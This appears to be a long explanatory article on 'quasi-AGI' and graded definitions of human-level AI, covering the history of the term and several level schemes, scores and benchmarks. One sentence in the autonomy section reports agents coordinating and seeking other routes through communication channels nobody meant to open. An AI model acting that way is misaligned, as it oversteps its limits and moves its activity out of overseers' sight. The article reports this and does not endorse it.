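# Quasi-AGI and graded definitions of human-level AI

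## What does "quasi-AGI" mean, and why grade human-level AI at all?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. Narrow AI is built for one task or a small, bounded set of tasks, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Quasi-AGI is a loose term for systems between the two, with no established technical definition. A workable definition is a general-purpose system that meets a stated human baseline on most cognitive tasks but falls clearly short on some. Checking whether a system qualifies requires specifying the baseline, which is the person or group used for comparison, such as the median skilled adult.

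Placing a system between narrow and general AI requires two more terms, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do at a given level of performance. A system can be high in one and low in the other. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs that learn to predict text), which were general but barely articulate. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is high in both, far exceeding people across virtually all cognitive domains.

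Writers use several related labels loosely. "Weak AGI" usually means a system that clears a low bar for generality, unlike "weak AI", an old synonym for narrow AI. "Proto-AGI" suggests an early, incomplete form of AGI, and Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, applied the label to GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI released in September 2026. "Near-AGI" means that a system is close to AGI, as when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described himself as "basically 70 to 80% there" in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. These last two labels imply that AGI comes next, whereas "quasi-AGI" describes only an uneven set of abilities, which could stay uneven for a long time.

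### The history of the term

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to 1997, when Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used it in a paper about arms races. *Nanotechnology and International Security* discusses AGI alongside molecular manufacturing as a danger to military stability. In keeping with that concern, Gubrud defined AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can take a person's place in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. These systems need not be conscious or resemble the brain, as long as they can do the work, which ranges from running a mine to planning a battle.

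Gubrud also doubted that machines would ever exactly match human intelligence. A computer that could reason like a person would not get tired, would have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and would not need twenty years of schooling for each new copy. A machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would therefore probably surpass it. He expected AI to evolve through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence".

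The people who made the term popular did not know of his paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel preferred this to "strong AI" because the opposite term, "weak AI", seemed needlessly rude about systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for the idea that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. The book came out in 2005 according to Goertzel, or 2007 according to TRT World.

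*agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on how the term spread, quotes Goertzel's definition of AGI as systems that have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems that were unknown to them when they were created. This definition doesn't compare the systems with people, whereas Gubrud's test was whether a machine could replace a human worker. A system could meet either standard without meeting the other, so the disagreement over what AGI means is about as old as the term.

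This mattered little at first because the term served mainly to set a direction, which researchers could share without agreeing on how they would know when they had reached the goal. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term appealed to researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as games and wanted to return to its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" that divided the field into people doing meaningful work and everyone else. The blog New Savanna (2022) concludes that AGI was "an aspirational term, not a technical one".

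### The choices inside "human-level"

Most current definitions compare AI with people, but "human-level" doesn't specify which people, which tasks, what level of reliability, or what tools, time and money. Comparing a pocket calculator, a median adult and an accountant shows how much each choice matters.

The calculator beats both the adult and the accountant at multiplying eight-digit numbers, but it cannot even start a family's tax return, which the adult muddles through and the accountant does well. The tasks used to define AGI have changed in a similar way. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would grease a car as well as read Shakespeare, and Gubrud wanted his to pilot aeroplanes. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world when it became obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle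 objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. This change would have brought AGI closer even if the machines had not improved.

The share of tasks a system can do matters as much as the kind of task. OpenAI's 2018 charter requires AGI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A commenter under the forum post *AGI is Here* applies a much stricter rule, under which a system is narrow if it can't do any one of the tasks a typical person can do on a computer. Every quasi-AGI is narrow AI under that rule, but some would already count as AGI under a rule that requires only "most" tasks.

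A program that prepares tax returns about as well as the median adult is human-level if the baseline is that adult, but well below human level if the baseline is an accountant. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult" as its baseline. *AGI*, a short overview from METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, uses expert level. An expert baseline is more demanding than it looks, because nobody is an expert in everything. A system that matched accountants at tax, translators at Greek and radiologists at reading scans would be more capable overall than any person who has ever lived, even if it never beat a specialist at the specialist's own job.

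Reliability can reverse the verdict again. Suppose the program gets 90% of tax returns right, the median adult 80% and the accountant 99%. The program beats the adult, but a client would be unwise to replace the accountant with it. Small error rates also add up over long jobs. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it will finish a hundred-step job without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). A system can therefore score at a human level on short tasks and still fail most long ones.

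The comparison also depends on tools, time and money. With a calculator, the median adult multiplies as well as the calculator does, and with good tax software the adult gets closer to the accountant, so allowing tools raises the level the program must reach. A program that matches the accountant's work still cannot replace the accountant if the computing power for each return costs more than the accountant's fee.

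Tools affect AI test results, just as they affect the adult's. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software around a model that controls its tools, memory and context. The same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Whether Astra should have the adapter when compared with people using pencil and paper depends on the purpose of the comparison.

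Five definitions side by side show how differently their authors have made these choices.

| Definition | Which people | Which tasks | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* | Whoever would otherwise do the job | Essentially any phase of industrial or military operations | Complexity and speed at least equal to the human brain's |
| Goertzel, as quoted in *agi (disambiguation)* | None named | A variety of complex problems, including new ones | Some self-understanding and self-control |
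| OpenAI's charter, as quoted by METR | "Humans", with no percentile | Most economically valuable work | High autonomy |
| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult | The breadth of human cognition | None in the one-sentence version |
| METR's own | Experts | The vast majority of non-physical work | Includes complex projects that last months |

None of these short definitions gives a success rate, a budget or a list of permitted tools.

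### Why the vagueness matters more as systems improve

The philosopher Nick Bostrom told TRT World that the differences between definitions of AGI hardly mattered when it was very far off, but that as it gets closer, "details of the terrain come into view". Similarly, a driver leaving Chicago can simply head for California's Bay Area, since the roads to San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose are the same for most of the way, but has to choose a city near the end of the trip.

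A calculator falls short of every definition in the table, so in 1975 people with different ideas of AGI could all agree that it did not exist. Once a system meets some of the definitions and misses others, the same people will disagree about whether AGI exists even if they agree about everything the system can do. That has now happened. Musser wrote in September 2026 that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but that AI systems still lack essential faculties by others. Johnson reports that four scholars at the University of California, San Diego consider current language models to be AGI already. R&D World quotes Brockman's forecast of an AGI that is "still going to be jagged", meaning strong on some tasks and weak on others that people would consider similar, but able to do almost any intellectual task at a computer. Someone with a stricter definition could accept that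 forecast and call the result quasi-AGI.

Grading is one way to address this. Researchers specify a baseline and a range of tasks, test the system, and report how much of the range it covers and how well it performs. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a series of levels in 2023, and *A Definition of AGI* offers a score from 0% to 100%. Someone still has to choose the tasks and the people used as the baseline, but readers who disagree about where AGI begins can use the same measurements and see which choice they disagree about.

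### Objections to grading

Grading assumes that general intelligence comes in degrees. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that it may instead be something a system either has or lacks, like Turing-completeness, the ability in principle to carry out any computation. Even simple machines can be Turing-complete. If general intelligence works the same way, a system could rise steadily through the grades and still lack it. This is a serious possibility, but there would still be differences worth grading. Turing-complete computers can differ enormously in speed and memory, and generally intelligent systems could differ just as much in skill, reliability and cost.

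*AGI is not a milestone* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that no level of capability is especially significant. The first atomic bomb obviously worked and affected the world immediately. The essay argues that neither will be true of AGI, because an AI system's effects depend on how people use it, and that changes only as fast as businesses and institutions do. On this view, there are competing definitions because people care about AGI for its effects but have to define it by properties of the system, which are only weakly linked to those effects. This is a good argument against waiting for a single announcement, and if anything it favours measuring abilities by degrees.

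The most radical view is that general intelligence never made sense as a concept. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American. In her view, different problems call for different abilities, and these can work against each other. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, which is partly why they plan badly. Another objection concerns measurement. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a common factor called g, which Goertzel counts among the attractions of the name AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan replies that such tests reflect the values and conditions of their time. Schoolchildren now pass calculus classes that were out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, but they are not necessarily more intelligent. If he is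 right, the baseline of "a well-educated adult" changes from century to century.

Goertzel partly agrees, writing that no real intelligence is totally general, though some systems are more general than others. Gopnik's example of the children shows that no mind is best at everything, but that is compatible with Goertzel's weaker claim. The remaining dispute is whether machines' abilities rise together closely enough for a single level or number to describe them. If a system's strength in mathematics predicts almost nothing about its memory or planning, then calling it "mostly human-level" only summarises separate test results, and those results would be more useful than the grade.

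## How do level schemes grade performance and breadth?

One way to keep a grade informative is to grade performance and generality separately. A chess program can then score high on performance and low on generality, and nobody has to decide whether it is more intelligent than a chatbot. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out the best-known scheme of this kind. The paper came from Google DeepMind, and its co-authors included Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI some twenty years earlier. A later revision renamed the fourth level from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional".

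### Six principles

Morris and colleagues started from nine existing definitions and related ideas, including the Turing test, OpenAI's charter and five challenges from the psychologist Gary Marcus, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. They drew six principles that a definition of AGI should follow from the strengths and weaknesses of these nine.

1. It should describe what a system can do, not how it does it. A system need not think as people do, and it need not be conscious, which nobody has an agreed way of checking.
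2. It should cover both generality and performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. The DeepMind authors replied that breadth is not enough if a model's code or mathematics is unreliable.
3. It should require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks concern a system's own thinking and learning, such as picking up a new skill or recognising when to ask for help.
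4. It should depend on potential, not deployment. A system that could do a job qualifies even if the law or public unease keeps it out of the workplace.
5. It should use tasks that people value in real life, a property that researchers call ecological validity, even when other tests are easier to score.
6. It should describe a path with several levels instead of a single finish line.

The fourth and fifth principles can conflict. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as an expert at its one task because it draws better than most people. They add that it may be only competent in practice, since most users struggle to write instructions that produce its best work. The same program could get different levels from a test of potential, which would use a skilled operator, and a test that resembles real life, which would use an ordinary customer.

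### The levels and their cut-offs

The scheme is a table with rows for performance and two columns for scope. Narrow systems do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while general systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below are from the paper and mostly date from 2023. The paper calls their placings approximate.

| Level | Cut-off | Narrow examples | General examples |
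|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
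| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

A system at the 90th percentile does a task at least as well as 90% of the comparison group. That group contains only adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing leaves out people who are not literate and fluent in English. This makes the standard much higher for specialised work. For reading chest scans, the comparison group is radiologists, so a Competent system has to match the median radiologist.

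The lowest AI level compares systems with unskilled humans rather than with percentiles of skilled adults, and the scheme includes no way to convert between the two measures. Someone with no training might match the bottom 5% of skilled adults at one task and the bottom 30% at another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores several definitions of AGI against a common checklist, gives the scheme only partial credit on this point because the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification.

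The top level, "Superhuman", means better than every person. AlphaFold is a superhuman narrow system because it predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists. A superhuman general system would outperform everyone across a wide range of tasks, and might also do things no person can, such as communicating with animals.

The levels help readers compare rival definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI at Emerging, Legg's own earlier definition at Competent, and the definition in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional.

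### How many tasks are "most"?

A general system earns a level by reaching the cut-off on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some and worse on others. "Levels of AGI" rated the leading language models of September 2023 as Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. It therefore rated them Emerging AGI overall.

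The word "most" matters a great deal here. Suppose testers compare a system with skilled adults on ten tasks and get these percentiles.

| Task | Percentile among skilled adults | Level on this task |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a news article | 99 | Exceptional |
| Solving algebra problems | 97 | Expert |
| Summarising a long report | 95 | Expert |
| Writing a short program | 93 | Expert |
| Answering history questions | 92 | Expert |
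| Drafting a business letter | 91 | Expert |
| Interpreting a chart | 78 | Competent |
| Planning a week of deliveries | 63 | Competent |
| Learning a new card game by playing it | 35 | Emerging |
| Keeping track of a client's wishes for a month | 12 | Emerging |

If "most" means at least six tasks out of ten, the sixth-highest score sets the overall level. That score is 91, so the system is an Expert AGI. Requiring at least seven or eight tasks would make it a Competent AGI. Requiring at least nine would make the same system an Emerging AGI, because its ninth-highest score is 35. That is two levels below Expert and the same level as the 2023 version of ChatGPT.

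Morris and colleagues do not say which rule is right. They write that a system which passes "the majority" of a future benchmark at some level can count as general at that level. They also decline to fix a percentage, but expect it to be very high and probably short of 100%, because individual people are uneven too and a system with broad but imperfect abilities would still have large effects. Nine out of ten fits that expectation better than six, so they would probably rate the invented system as Emerging.

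Any rule of this kind also ignores most of the scores. Under the six-task rule, the system could lose the four abilities at the bottom of the table and remain an Expert AGI. Under the nine-task rule, raising its eight best scores to 99 would not change its level, but raising its card game score from 35 to 50 would lift it to Competent. "Levels of AGI" partly deals with this by recommending that developers report the mixture of levels in model cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and limits. A buyer learns much more from "Emerging overall, but at least Expert on six tasks out of ten" than from either label alone.

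### Autonomy as a separate scale

OpenAI's charter includes high autonomy in its definition of AGI, while Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately. They think better abilities make it possible to give a system more independence, but people still choose how much to give it. Their second scale describes how a person and a system share the work, and the last column shows the general system that they think would probably make each arrangement workable.

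| Autonomy level | Who does what | General system likely to make it workable |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Not applicable |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates small parts of it | None needed; narrow AI is enough |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | Competent AGI |
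| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does subtasks | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI works fully autonomously | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

The highest feasible level of autonomy is not always the best one. A driving test, for example, requires a car that the candidate drives, even if driverless cars are on sale. The risks also change with the level of autonomy. "Levels of AGI" associates tools with the loss of human skills, collaborators with people forming one-sided attachments to machines, and autonomous agents with the concentration of power and with systems that pursue the wrong goals.

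Companies already offer agents without having reached Exceptional AGI. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of its agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". This is some evidence against the order in the table, but it doesn't refute it, because Morris and colleagues assume that a Level 5 agent does what people intend without constant supervision and consults them when it should. A company can leave a system unattended long before it meets that condition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind report, describes groups of agents that began to coordinate and look for other routes when standard approaches failed, sometimes through communication channels that nobody had meant to open.

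Separating capability from autonomy at least makes the disagreement over autonomy visible. A critic who thinks AGI must act independently can ask for a level on both scales. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates the scheme highly for stating exactly what part autonomy plays in it.

### Other ladders

The table of levels has only two columns for scope, even though its authors define generality as a range of tasks, which could have any width. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the scheme a valuable starting point but maintain that generality comes in degrees. They propose a zero point and five levels:

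- G.1: one task, such as a single game
- G.2: a closely related set of tasks, such as board games
- G.3: several domains that call for different abilities, such as language and logic
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains
- G.5: all human cognitive tasks in all domains

They rate the Go program AlphaGo at G.1 and Waymo's self-driving car at G.2, a difference that the single "narrow" column cannot show. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both get G.3, although Claude was much more capable and could use tools such as a web browser. The scale does not separate them because it requires a system to "master" tasks or "operate successfully" without setting a percentile cut-off for performance. The difference between the two models appears on a separate scale for the complexity of the goals that a system can handle.

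Testers could easily combine the two approaches by reporting, for each performance level, the share of tasks on which a system reaches it. The invented system above is at least Expert on 60% of its tasks and at least Competent on 80%. Those figures don't depend on the definition of "most".

In *Keep the Future Human*, by contrast, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) uses a single scale with three tiers above ordinary general-purpose AI. Weak AGI performs tasks at an average human level and sometimes exceeds it. Partial AGI performs most tasks at the level of a human expert, with significant but limited autonomy. Full AGI autonomously performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, learns efficiently and applies its knowledge in new areas. In March 2025 Aguirre gave OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 as examples of weak AGI. He thought that o3 with added tools might be partial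 AGI, at least in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences.

Aguirre deliberately makes performance, breadth and autonomy rise together across his tiers, because he believes that their combination makes people so effective and would allow machines to replace them wholesale. He suggests reading the letters AGI as "autonomous", "general" and "intelligence". The drawback is that some plausible systems fit none of the tiers. A system that matched experts at every intellectual task but needed a person to approve each step would exceed partial AGI in breadth and fall short of full AGI in autonomy. He does say that the tiers mark points on continuous spectra, not sharp divisions. The baseline for the lowest tier is also inconsistent. It is the average human in his table of definitions but the typical professional in the accompanying text, and the two differ greatly in skill at tasks such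 as preparing tax returns.

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a scale with five stages. The first is chatbots, which can hold a conversation. The second is reasoners, which can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. The third is agents, which can spend days acting for a user. The fourth is innovators, which can help to invent things, and the fifth is organisations, which can do the work of an entire organisation. OpenAI placed itself at the first stage, close to the second.

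These stages name kinds of work, with no percentiles and no rule about breadth, so systems will not necessarily reach them in order. A program might run errands for days but reason less well than someone with a doctorate, which would make it an agent but not a reasoner. Another might help to discover a drug but be of no use for anything else. The last stage changes the comparison from a single person to a group.

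The four schemes therefore place a quasi-AGI at different levels. In the table, "quasi-AGI" means a system that matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks and falls clearly short on the rest.

| Ladder | Where the quasi-AGI falls | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Competent AGI if a bare majority of tasks is enough; Emerging AGI if nearly all are necessary | The meaning of "most" |
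| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | G.4 | How the weak tasks are spread across domains |
| Aguirre | Weak AGI | Expert performance and more autonomy, which would make it partial AGI |
| OpenAI's five stages | No fixed stage | Which kinds of work the system can do |

### The comparison with driving automation

Morris and colleagues compare their levels with the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) levels for self-driving vehicles, which they say have made discussion of policy and progress clearer. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary of the SAE scale, the person does all the driving at Level 0 and has help from a single automated system at Level 1. At Level 2, several automated functions work together, but the driver has to stay engaged. A Level 3 car handles everything under certain conditions while the driver stands ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no intervention under specific conditions,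 and a Level 5 car never needs a driver.

The analogy supports the general idea of levels. The SAE scale replaces "Is this car self-driving?" with a better question about who has to pay attention and when. AGI levels could do the same for "Is this AGI?"

The analogy with the SAE driving levels is limited because the two schemes measure different things. An SAE level describes how the driver and the car divide the work, which a manufacturer can decide in advance. But to show that a system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, someone has to recruit the adults and run the tests. The SAE levels are more like the autonomy scale than the performance table, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted them to grade autonomy from A.0 to A.5, with Waymo's car at A.4. Morris and colleagues note that a car at SAE Level 5 would probably be a Level 4 or 5 *narrow* AI in their scheme.

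Driving is also a single job with recognisable limits. Snow, darkness and heavy traffic make it harder, but the aim is always to get a vehicle somewhere safely. A taxi that works only in certain cities can still be Level 4, and passengers can look up which cities it covers. The label "Competent AGI" means that a system meets the standard on most tasks, but it does not identify the exceptions. Users need to know those exceptions just as much as passengers need to know where the taxi operates.

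### The missing task set

Confidently assigning a level to a general system requires an agreed set of tasks, and none exists. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open which tasks should count, what share of them a system has to pass, and whether some should be compulsory. They chose not to propose a benchmark because the work is complex and they wanted many organisations and disciplines to have a say. They do say that a benchmark should cover language, mathematics, spatial and social reasoning, learning and creativity, and include open-ended tasks that people might have to judge.

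The list of tasks can matter as much as the meaning of "most". Under the nine-in-ten rule, the invented system was Emerging. Suppose testers replace its translation task with eleven tasks, one for each of eleven languages, and it does equally well on all of them. The system is now at least Competent on eighteen of the twenty tasks, which is exactly nine in ten. It has risen to Competent AGI because the testers divided up a subject it was already good at.

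Compulsory tasks would instead hold a system's level down. "Levels of AGI" describes metacognitive abilities, such as learning new tasks, as prerequisites for generality. If learning the card game were compulsory, the system's score of 35 would keep it at Emerging even under the lenient six-task rule. A quasi-AGI has weaknesses by definition, so the choice of compulsory tasks alone could determine its level.

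"Levels of AGI" calls for a "living benchmark" with a procedure for inventing new tasks and agreeing on them, because nobody can list everything that a general intelligence might do. Testers could show that a system had not reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. If the system kept passing, including on newly added tasks, they could eventually assume that any undiscovered failures were too specialised to matter in practice. This is sensible advice, but it fits awkwardly with the rule about "most" tasks, which lets a system fail some ordinary tasks and keep its level.

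If a benchmark keeps growing, developers cannot train a model on tasks that have yet to be added. But growth also makes levels less stable. A system could drop from Competent to Emerging because testers had added tasks that it failed, and they would have to retest it to compare it fairly with a later model. Every new task would need its own sample of skilled adults. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that there is also no established procedure for changing the levels or benchmarks. Whoever runs the benchmark would be free to change them even when a decision might depend on the result.

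*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises a more basic objection. People differ greatly in education, culture and access to tools, and they do well mainly on the kinds of task their surroundings have prepared them for. The paper argues that "human-level" therefore compares a machine with a particular population doing particular tasks, and cannot serve as a theoretical definition of general intelligence. That seems right, but it does little to weaken a scheme meant to measure abilities that people value. It does mean that choosing the tasks is partly a decision about what to value, which further testing cannot settle.

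DeepMind was still working on tests for the levels more than two years after they first appeared. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues present a framework of ten cognitive abilities as a follow-up to the levels in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). They conclude that existing benchmarks are not sufficient to evaluate those abilities reliably.

### How DeepMind used the levels in 2026

Genewein and colleagues, whose co-authors include Legg, use the ladder as a reference point for a report on what might come after AGI. They define AGI informally as a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and equate this with Competent AGI. The two differ slightly, because the median human cannot translate Greek at all, while Competent AGI has to match the median among people who can. The framework of Burnell and colleagues uses a third baseline, a representative sample of adults with at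 least an upper secondary education. DeepMind researchers have thus used three comparison groups, and a system could match one but fall short of another.

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for superintelligence than the original table does. Level 5 requires a system to beat every individual, whereas they require it to beat large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of experts spending ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, and at least ten times faster. A system that equalled human experts across a broad range of tasks without surpassing them would fall between AGI and superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues don't name this stage because they treat intelligence as a continuum, an idea they take from a formal measure by Legg and Marcus Hutter, and see no need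 for finer steps.

They describe current models as "already superhuman in many respects (but not yet general enough)". They cite feats such as generating hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch and translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. The weaknesses they name are continual learning (acquiring knowledge and skills over time), robust planning, and very long tasks that require a model to keep track of a lot of material. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because its weakest abilities will be the last to reach the median.

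The report does not assign current models a level. If they are not yet Competent AGI, however, the original table can only class them as Emerging among general AI systems, the same level as ChatGPT in 2023.

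## How can a profile of abilities become a score?

A percentage can record smaller steps than a scheme that puts ChatGPT and its much more capable successors at the same level. *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published in October 2025, scores AI systems on a scale where 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 57%. The paper divides cognition into ten domains, tests each one and adds up the results. Adding them up largely determines how much a serious weakness counts.

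### The AGI Score

Under the paper's definition, an AGI must match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. This psychological theory draws on more than a century of test results and on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at repeating lists of digits are also good at repeating lists of words, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability.

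CHC theory arranges abilities in three layers. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as memory span, are at the bottom. Broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems, are in the middle, and the general factor g is at the top. Publishers have revised almost all major intelligence tests to reflect this theory since the late 1990s.

The AGI Score uses only the lower two layers. It gives each of ten broad domains up to 10 points and does not estimate g.

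| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning, understanding what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
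| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information for days | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

A third of the 30-point gain came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked altogether in these tests. Speed and the two long-term memory domains did not improve. GPT-5 got full marks in only two domains, so it falls short of quasi-AGI if the baseline is full marks and "most" means more than half the domains.

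These scores are now old. In August 2026, the project's website, also called *A Definition of AGI*, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, has forecast later scores, but the forecasts can't replace testing the models. Newer models would probably score quite differently on some abilities. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, the ability to work out unstated rules from feedback, which the paper links to the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. GPT-6 Astra's results on that benchmark suggest that it would do better, but this would add only one point to its score because adaptation is worth 1% of the total.

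### How human tests became pass marks

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a large collection of tasks from several kinds of sources and how to judge them. Testers can use the best tests available at the time, because Hendrycks and colleagues did not build a single automated exam.

School and university exams test much of the knowledge and writing. A model earns a point for physics by scoring 5, the top grade, on two Advanced Placement exams, which American students take for university credit. It needs to earn the points for only two of the three sciences to get full marks in science. For writing, it needs at least 4 out of 6 on essay questions from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school.

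Other tasks come from psychologists' tests. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by an unstated rule, guided only by being told "right" or "wrong". The rule changes without warning, and the person has to notice. Fewer than 15 errors earns the point for adaptation. Raven's Progressive Matrices show a grid of shapes with one missing, and the person works out the pattern. The assessment uses its own two private sets of these puzzles, presented in both pictures and words.

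Many of the remaining pass marks come from existing AI benchmarks, such as more than 90% on a set of competition algebra problems. Long-term memory needed new tasks. In one, a model reads a 3,000-word story and answers questions about the plot after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The questions come in a new session, so the story is no longer in the text the model is working on.

Pass marks make the score easy to calculate but hide information. For each format of the Raven puzzles, a model gets no points below the human median, one point from the 50th percentile and two points from the 90th. Its score for a format therefore stays the same as it improves from the 51st percentile to the 89th, then doubles at the 90th.

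The pass marks also imply different human baselines. A model has to match the typical well-educated adult at listing uses of a pencil in a minute. An Advanced Placement grade of 5 often corresponds to the 80th percentile of people who take the exam, and full marks on the Raven puzzles require the 90th percentile. Few graduates would do that well at everything. "A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested areas, which is a much higher standard than having a degree. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that it has 57% of an ordinary graduate's abilities.

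### DeepMind's cognitive profile

Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier efforts, including the AGI Score, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their framework, published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, also has ten parts, called faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

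The two lists overlap, but they divide cognition differently. The AGI Score treats mathematics as a separate domain, whereas DeepMind treats mathematical knowledge as part of memory and tests its use under reasoning or problem solving. DeepMind lists attention, metacognition and social cognition as separate faculties. It leaves speed out of its ten faculties because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. It recommends measuring speed alongside every faculty.

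The protocol has three stages:

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, stay private so that developers cannot train on them, and go through an independent audit.
2. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
3. Testers work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty, and plot the ten results as a profile.

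Burnell and colleagues prefer a profile because AI abilities are uneven. They expect a system that is below the human median on even one faculty to struggle with some real tasks. They do not add the ten results together, but they single out systems that are above the median on all ten and systems that reach the 99th percentile on all ten, so a system's weakest faculty determines whether it meets either standard.

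Few people are also above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be (0.5 to the power of 10). People's abilities tend to be correlated, so the true proportion is higher, but it is still well below half. A system above every median would therefore match at least half the sample on each faculty and be more consistently capable than most people in it.

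A profile still requires some aggregation, because testers must combine the results of many tasks into a single result for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues mention simply combining the task scores, or using item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability from which questions someone gets right and how hard those questions are. They also want testers to report the uncertainty in each result, partly because a model can give very different answers when the same task is repeated.

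### What the contest produced

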